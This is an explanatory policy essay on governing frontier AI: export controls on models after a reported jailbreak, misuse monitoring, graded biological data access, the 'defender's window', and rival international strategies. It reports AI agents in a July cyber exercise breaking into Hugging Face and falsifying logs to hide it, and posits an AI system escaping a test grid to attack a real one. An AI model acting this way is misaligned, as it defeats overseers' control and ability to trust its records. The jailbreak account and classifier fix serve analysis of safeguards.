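A restriction can cut off far more people than intended if a company cannot apply it selectively. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so the company suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

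The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026), the jailbreak let Fable 5 identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It later named GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 among the models that could do the same.

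Anthropic was right to compare Fable 5 with what attackers could already use. But it ran the comparison itself, and a few simple flaws cannot show everything a jailbreak might unlock. Its stronger evidence was that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber functions.

Nationality was also a poor way to judge who was dangerous. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a German hospital's security team. A rule based on verified identity and purpose would have matched access to risk more closely, but Anthropic would have needed a way to check both before the order arrived.

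The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. CyberScoop reports that this followed weeks of negotiation and an agreement on new safeguards. Anthropic added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of tests and sends the request to an older model. The classifier may not help much against a different technique. Mythos 5 initially returned only for vetted American organisations. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

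### What monitoring can catch

Anthropic has reported banning a Yemen-based group that sought help with missiles. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can sometimes notice such a project because it can look at many requests together. A single question about fuel or steering might come from an engineering student, but a long series of them may indicate that someone is developing a weapon.

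A group may get some help from a model before anyone recognises a pattern of misuse. If a monitoring system has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the group each day, the group can use the model for ten days on average before a ban. It can then open another account or switch to an open-weight model, which the developer cannot monitor. Identity checks make it harder to return, but the group keeps what it has already learned. The number of bans is a poor measure of success, since nobody knows how many groups escaped notice.

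Closer monitoring also creates a risk for defenders, who may have to send a company details of flaws they have not yet fixed. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, checks in with OpenAI more often during high-risk work. Customers can opt out of having OpenAI train on their data, but they still have to trust the company to protect it.

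### Graded controls on biological data

In biology, a developer can restrict what a model learns as well as who uses it. In February 2026, researchers proposed graded controls on sensitive biological data, with stricter limits on access to more dangerous data. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would apply to data that could teach a model how to make a human pathogen spread more easily or escape a vaccine.

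The decision procedure leads to different restrictions for different data. The genome of a common virus may already be in public databases, so restricting a new copy would inconvenience many scientists and prevent little harm. New measurements of which changes make a virus spread faster are a much better candidate for restriction, because few people need them, an attacker could not easily get them elsewhere, and they could improve a tool for designing harmful viruses. Vaccine designers are among the few who need them, so a regulator could let vetted teams train models on them in a secure computing facility without taking copies away.

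Restricting access to data can limit a dual-use capability even when controls on the model fail. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability by training it further on public virus sequences. This would have been much harder if those sequences had not been public. Data controls work best on new data, because a government cannot recall data that thousands of laboratories have already copied.

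Data controls may also last longer than limits on a cyber model. Someone without the measurements would have to repeat the experiments, which takes a laboratory, skilled staff and perhaps years. But AI might eventually predict the missing results from open data, so regulators would need to review each restriction regularly. They could relax it when the data became available elsewhere, or when a vaccine or treatment made the pathogen much less dangerous.

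Strict limits on access could discourage countries from sharing the samples that disease surveillance depends on. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the World Health Organization because it feared that companies would use them to make vaccines it could not afford. Governments might react similarly if their scientists supplied samples and then could not see the resulting data. Giving access to vetted scientists in the countries that supply samples would reduce this problem, but it would also create more places from which someone could steal the data.

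Governments can also restrict the experiments that produce dangerous data. A US policy from July 2026 covers high-risk life-sciences research. Stopping an experiment prevents anyone from stealing its results, but it also deprives vaccine designers of them. A national policy cannot stop a laboratory abroad from doing the same work, whereas graded access at least lets defenders learn from data that already exist.

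### How many months a restriction buys

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited time, a "defender's window", to strengthen defences before advanced hacking tools become widely available. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. If the same gap applied to Astra, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027.

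Defenders have less time than this if they have to wait for access. The useful time is:

lag of open-weight models − defenders' wait for access

Suppose defenders need a month to find a flaw and maintainers need two weeks to patch it. On the earlier figures, organisations outside health care then take two to three months to install the patch, so the whole process takes 3.5 to 4.5 months. If defenders get the model immediately, a seven-month lag is long enough, but a four-month lag is enough only for the faster organisations. If defenders wait two months for vetting, between two and five months remain, and many organisations will not finish in time.

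Hospitals take about 16 months on average to install a patch, so they would need nearly 18 months in total. An open-weight model would arrive 11 to 14 months before they finished. The backlog from Project Glasswing suggests that even the first steps can take too long.

A restriction still has some value if defenders don't finish before attackers catch up, because the flaws they have repaired stay repaired. Defenders may also have a better model by then. At the rate of progress the institute estimated in February, a lead of 4 to 7 months would let the best closed models complete tasks roughly 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as those open-weight models could complete. That lead helps defenders find flaws, but it does little to protect a hospital that cannot install the repairs.

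The lag would also shrink if open-weight developers made faster progress, and would end at once if someone stole a restricted model's weights. Planning for four months is therefore safer than counting on seven. The estimate is of little use for biology because it covers only cyber tasks. Even if the same lag applied, it would be shorter than the time Moderna needed for its COVID-19 vaccine.

### Who gets left out

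Restricted access tends to favour organisations that are already well protected. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, notes that Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are using GPT-6 Cyber, while many of the open-source projects that large companies rely on have no corporate defence budget. Independent maintainers may therefore receive more reports from other people's AI tools without being able to use the best tools. They may also be the last to prepare for attackers with similar capabilities.

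To reduce the cost, OpenAI committed one billion dollars in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for organisations that protect essential services. If the programme reached 200,000 organisations, it could spend 5,000 dollars on each, which might pay for useful scans but not for a security engineer. OpenAI also promised Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified government body under a policy for the United States, though Daybreak Red would remain at the standard price.

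A company can also help people without giving them access. OpenAI spent 1.2 million dollars using GPT-6 Cyber to search for vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used around the world. The Vanguard USA cites one report that the project produced exploits for 948 vulnerabilities and another that it produced patches for 948 potential issues. Either way, each one cost about 1,270 dollars. OpenAI says it now uses a significant amount of its computing power for free work on open-source projects. Such help is probably the best reply to O'Shei's objection, provided that OpenAI sends finished patches and the maintainers have time to check them.

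Subsidies do less to answer the objection that restricted access favours allied states. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber security agency, national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, and a Ukrainian ministry among those with access. OpenAI can reply that some benefits spread further. Polish researchers used its models to help find six flaws in MikroTik's router software, and the manufacturer's fixes are available to customers everywhere. But a country outside the programme cannot use the model to test its own power stations or government software.

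Such a country may also doubt that the access is purely defensive, because participants in a 2026 NATO-affiliated exercise used Daybreak while building and deploying AI agents for cyber operations.

### The case for open-weight defence

An open-weight model avoids many of these problems. A defender in any country can run one without a company's permission, adapt it to local software, and keep details of unpatched flaws inside its own network. No foreign government can cut off access overnight, as happened to users of Fable 5. Some security researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA.

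The risk from those attackers is also the main argument against releasing more capable open-weight models. Anyone can remove the safeguards from these models, and developers cannot ban users or recall a model after discovering that it has a dangerous ability. Attackers may also benefit more than defenders from equal access, because defenders are slow to install patches.

Supporters of open release can reply that these dangers matter only if the model gives attackers a capability they lack. If attackers already have an equally good open-weight model, withholding another mainly hurts defenders. This is a strong argument for releasing models that match what is already available, but it does not justify releasing the first much more capable one.

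A developer could therefore restrict its most capable model while defenders repair the most important systems, then publish the weights once comparable weights are available. In the meantime, it could release tools that favour defence, such as automatic patching. Countries without access to the best models would still lag for several months, so they would need early patches and technical help. If a less cautious developer released an equally capable model sooner, hospitals and other defenders would have less time to finish their repairs.

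## Choosing rules for and between states

A developer that withholds a dangerous model gains little time if a developer in another country releases one just as capable. Some restrictions therefore work only if several governments adopt them, and governments disagree about what to restrict. Some people want democracies, or just the United States, to stay ahead in AI. Others would speed up the development of defences, limit military uses by law, slow the whole field down, or threaten to sabotage a rival's most dangerous projects. These positions overlap, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued for two of them.

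### Staying ahead

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of AI chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share the economic and medical benefits with any country that joined. Amodei hoped that the coalition would grow until its last rivals would rather have those benefits than compete. The plan assumes that AI will give somebody great power, that democracies would use this power more safely than autocracies, and that they can keep their lead long enough for rivals to accept the offer.

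American policy under President Trump puts much more weight on keeping the lead in AI than on the offer. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI is "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that the best defence against attacks using Chinese models is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

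The administration rejects international authority over AI for the same reason. In February, the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The panel studies AI and cannot regulate it, but AP (2026) reported that an American diplomat told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate".

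It is unclear how much of a lead the chip restrictions can preserve. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, but he says it orders few of the American chips it is allowed to buy because it is trying to build its own. Restrictions can therefore slow a rival now but give it a reason to stop depending on American chips later. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A rival that believes this has little reason to accept Amodei's offer.

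A much larger lead might persuade the rival to give up, or frighten it into the kind of preventive attack discussed earlier. Amodei's strategy needs a coalition whose lead is big enough to end the competition and whose rivals trust it not to destroy them. Sharing benefits might help build that trust, though a coalition that no longer feared its rivals could stop sharing.

### Building defences first

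A government can make attacks harder without first deciding who should lead. This is the appeal of differential technology development, the policy of prioritising protective technologies, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more political version, "defensive acceleration" or "d/acc", in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He argued that people are freer and safer where defence is easy, because they depend less on a powerful authority to protect them.

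Buterin wants faster work on biological defences such as clean air, secure software, infrastructure that keeps working in a disaster, and tools that help people judge information. Governments could support this work with research grants and with standards for buildings and government purchases. They would not need a treaty, since a country that fits air filters or proves its software correct benefits even if no other country does the same.

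This position depends heavily on separating defence from offence. That is easy for an air filter but much harder for a general AI model, because a model that codes better can write both better patches and better exploits. A government that funds defensive tools may therefore still depend on models that help attackers. Defences also have to reach the people who need them, and AI that writes patches faster will not help a hospital that is slow to install them.

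Buterin has acknowledged that time may run out. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested preparing a last-resort "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies signed a new authorisation each week. He intended the pause to give defenders time to prepare, but it would require much more cooperation between governments than the rest of his programme.

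### Limiting military uses by law

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and about 100 governments want binding rules on how armed forces may use AI. They have focused on autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) defines these as weapons that, once activated by a person, can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

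Humanitarian law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Supporters of new rules argue that commanders cannot meet these duties with weapons whose effects they cannot predict. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restrict the rest. This approach avoids deciding whether a technology is defensive. For example, it would let a ship shoot down missiles automatically but forbid a drone from using the same software to target soldiers.

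Large majorities at the UN support some kind of limit on military AI, though General Assembly resolutions don't bind governments. In late 2025, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to continue discussing military AI, and 118 to 9 to demand human control over the command and communication systems of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States and Russia voted against both resolutions. Britain and France also voted against the second, even though both had already promised to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The resolution goes further than that promise because it also covers systems that detect an attack or carry messages.

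In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian resolution on AI in November by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, but the resolution expressly excludes military use. The full Assembly is due to consider it in December.

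The November review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva could have turned this support into treaty negotiations. The convention is a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding one. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. InfoCom (2026), a Greek outlet, says that Russia's procedural objections had earlier led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

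After a final night of argument, delegates gave the experts two more years, now with a mandate to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity.

The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block the result in 2028. If each had an independent 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, there would be about a 28 per cent chance that all would accept it, and several have already shown that they are far less willing than that. Supporters could instead write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but most major military powers stayed out of those treaties. Members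 may also leave when they feel threatened, as Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to do with the mine treaty in 2025.

Voluntary principles have not attracted more support from the major powers. At the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed.

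The most serious objection is that the rules would be hard to enforce. A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may be the same machine with a different setting, so inspecting it before a war reveals little about how an army will use it. Human approval can also become a formality, since an officer who has to approve 100 targets an hour has 36 seconds for each. Supporters can correctly reply that much of humanitarian law works without inspections, through training, weapons reviews, and trials after the fighting, but such law restrains a desperate army less than a careful one.

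### Slowing down together

The remaining cooperative proposal is to limit how quickly developers build more capable AI, whatever its use. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* called for this in July 2026, and Amodei supported it in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two depend on competitors and governments. Some politicians want to go further, including the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

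Supporters of slowing down believe that AI is improving faster than developers can learn to control it. They can point to a cyber exercise in July in which nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to VOA's account of a Reuters report. They also think many developers would slow down if their competitors did. A company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one.

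This can be compatible with Amodei's earlier strategy. A coalition with a 12-month lead could spend six months on safety tests and still be ahead, whereas one with a two-month lead could not. But the measures that preserve the lead, such as chip restrictions, may make its rival less willing to join an agreement.

An agreement would need a measurable limit, and computing power is the obvious candidate because training a leading model takes large data centres that are visible from satellites. But the limit would have to keep falling as methods improved. If developers could do three times as much with the same computing power each year, the limit would have to be cut by two-thirds annually to hold capability steady. Inspectors also could not tell from satellite images whether a data centre was being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions, so they would need access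 that could reveal commercial and military secrets.

The main danger is that a state gains more by cheating when everyone else obeys. Suppose two rivals start level and agree to work at half their normal speed. If one secretly continues at full speed, it is six months ahead after a year. If neither had signed, they would still be level.

### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, assumes that states cannot rely on each other's promises. It argues that no great power would let a rival build AI that could dominate it. The threatened state could steal information, hack the project to spoil its training, or bomb its data centres. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and says this already largely describes the situation.

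Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make the threat of sabotage more orderly by stating clearly what would provoke it and how they would escalate, and by building data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and to compete by strengthening their armed forces and producing chips domestically. They see a use for inspections that would reassure rivals that a project is not a bid for dominance.

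The most important weakness in the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nobody can say exactly when an AI project becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear explosion is obvious. A government may attack too early because it mistakes a harmless project for a threat, or too late because its spies missed the decisive improvement in software.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. If each success delays it by six months, holding it back for five years takes ten successes. With a 90 per cent chance of success each time, all ten would succeed only about 35 per cent of the time. If each attempt also had a 2 per cent chance of starting a war, the risk of war over ten attempts would be about 18 per cent. Supporters can reply that the threat of sabotage is supposed to make the attacks unnecessary. But the threat works only if the rival believes sabotage would succeed, and the rival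 can protect its data centres, hide them or build more. Some strategists mentioned earlier would encourage such resilience.

Wang, who co-wrote the strategy and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has become more worried about losing control of AI. In November 2026 he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" humans controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Threats between states do not address that danger unless they also slow development.

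### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have taken small steps towards cooperation on AI while still competing over it. In May 2026, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments formally announced the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

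ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to super intelligence and the Chinese one to AI. The two governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, but neither text limits any system, weapon or training run.

On 10 November, Bessent described somewhat more ambitious aims. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He still described the incident channel as being established.

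Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI always to remain under human control, a broader aim that does not specifically address military decisions. Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden was narrower and firmer, because both governments put in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

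An unwritten understanding can still influence what officials plan for, and the two leaders can return to it at the G20 summit in Miami in December. But the understanding leaves important terms undefined. Armed forces could disagree about whether a drone attack on one patrol boat is a "major" action, or whether merely switching the system on counts as human involvement. The Pentagon's existing policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean a person must approve every strike.

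The incident channel may prove more useful because it requires less of the two governments. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Both governments would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Deciding this during an incident would be much harder, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before one happens.

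### The White House accord

At home, the US government has mostly left control of AI to the companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main commitments, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), are that each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological threats, assign an internal team to check that this monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole system.

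The outside audits could make a real difference, because companies now do much of their own safety testing. But the companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord sets no common method of testing, so two companies could both pass with models that posed very different risks. The accord is voluntary, although it allows that governments may later turn its commitments into law. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, which means by about the beginning of February 2027.

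The accord is compatible with staying ahead because it does not limit what companies build or how fast they build it. It also does not restrict military use. Companies promise that their models will not hack into systems "in unintended ways", so a model that breaks into a foreign network on a government's instructions would not violate that promise.

### Two facts that divide the positions

The earlier evidence suggests that some AI tools mainly serve defence, while others serve both defence and attack. Formal proofs and automatic patching mostly help defenders, but tools that turn flaws into exploits help both sides. If all defensive AI were easy to distinguish from offensive AI, governments could accelerate the defensive kind and ban the offensive kind, and rivals would have little reason to object. If the two were inseparable, every defensive programme would look like preparation for an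 attack, which would strengthen the case for slowing all advanced AI or for staying ahead. Because tools differ, a government can reasonably prefer defensive acceleration for some and joint limits for others.

The positions also require different amounts of verification. Building defences requires little, since a country benefits from its own repairs whatever its rivals do. Staying ahead requires good intelligence about rivals but not their cooperation. Threatening sabotage requires even better intelligence, because a mistake could start a war, and a joint slowdown needs the most verification of the four.

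Supporters of these positions also disagree about how much a short lead is worth, which affects how good the verification has to be. In the earlier example, a state that cheated on a slowdown for a year gained a six-month lead. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 100 to that state, being caught ends the project and means a loss of 20, and inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of catching it each month. It then has about a 72 per cent chance of being caught during the year, and cheats only if it thinks a six-month lead is more than 51 per cent likely to be decisive. If the monthly chance of being caught is only 5 per cent, that threshold falls to 17 per cent.

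A state that expects AI progress to be gradual and easy to copy can accept an imperfectly verified slowdown, but one that expects a sudden breakthrough will want much better inspections, or will reject the agreement and try to make the breakthrough first. No experiment has settled which expectation is right, and a state that found out by racing ahead would have little reason to return to the negotiations.

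### One power grid, five answers

Suppose country A builds an AI system that attacks a copy of A's power grid, reports the flaws it finds and suggests repairs. If A's rival, B, uses some of the same control equipment, a flaw in that equipment is also a way into B's grid. This danger is realistic, since hackers linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 without modern AI.

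Supporters of all five positions would let A search its own grid, but they would treat the results very differently:

| Position | What A may do | What A must do | What A must not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay ahead and deter | Keep some flaws secret for use against B in a war | Protect the system from theft | Give B the system or the chips to build one |
| Build defences first | Search any equipment it relies on | Report shared flaws to the manufacturer and install repairs quickly | Spend public money on exploits beyond those needed to confirm flaws |
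| Limit military uses by law | Test its own grid and plan lawful military operations | Have a person approve and answer for any attack | Damage B's grid in peacetime, or cause disproportionate civilian harm in war |
| Slow down together | Use models within the agreed limit | Let outsiders evaluate the system and warn B of accidents | Train a more capable model for the task before the agreed tests |
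| Threaten sabotage | Keep a way to disable B's most dangerous AI project | Say which projects would provoke sabotage | Seek an AI advantage that would leave B defenceless |

The first row assumes that A belongs to the side meant to lead. If B built the same system, supporters of that position would try to deny B the chips. The rule is hard to turn into an agreement because B would have to accept limits that don't apply to A.

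If A deters B by threatening to sabotage its AI project, A might want to keep a few flaws in B's grid, because cutting the power is one way to stop a data centre. When B repairs its grid, it protects its hospitals but also makes its AI project harder to stop. Even an ordinary repair could therefore worry A, much as a missile defence can worry a state that relies on retaliation.

Current agreements would settle little. The Geneva talks concern weapons that select and attack targets, and probably don't cover software that A runs on a copy of its own grid. The Shenzhen understanding would matter only if both sides considered an attack on a power grid a major military action. The closest rules are voluntary norms that a group of government experts proposed in 2015 and the UN General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, states should not deliberately damage another country's critical infrastructure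 in ways that break international law, and should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.

B can use the second of these norms to check A's intentions without inspecting the AI system. A could promise to report every flaw in shared equipment to its manufacturer within 90 days. Suppose A finds 60 such flaws, and B's own engineers have independently found ten of them. If A keeps half of the 60 secret, the chance that all ten of B's are among those A reports is about 0.04 per cent, so B would almost certainly notice that some were missing.

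If A keeps only two flaws secret, however, the chance that B's ten include at least one of them is about 31 per cent. Even then, B could not be sure that A had hidden the flaw, because A's system might have missed it. B would also have to leave its own ten flaws unreported for 90 days to run the test. The promise could therefore stop A from building up a large stock of flaws, but not from keeping the one or two it might need for an attack. B would still have to separate its most important equipment from outside networks and be able to restore power by hand.

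A's system might also attack B by accident, if it left the copy of the grid, reached the internet and broke into B's real one. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both countries' leaders. But A would call even a deliberate attack an accident, so A's word alone should not reassure B much. A would be more convincing if it also told B which computers the system had entered, how to remove it and which flaws it had used. A deliberate attacker would be reluctant to share this information, because B could use it to end the attack.
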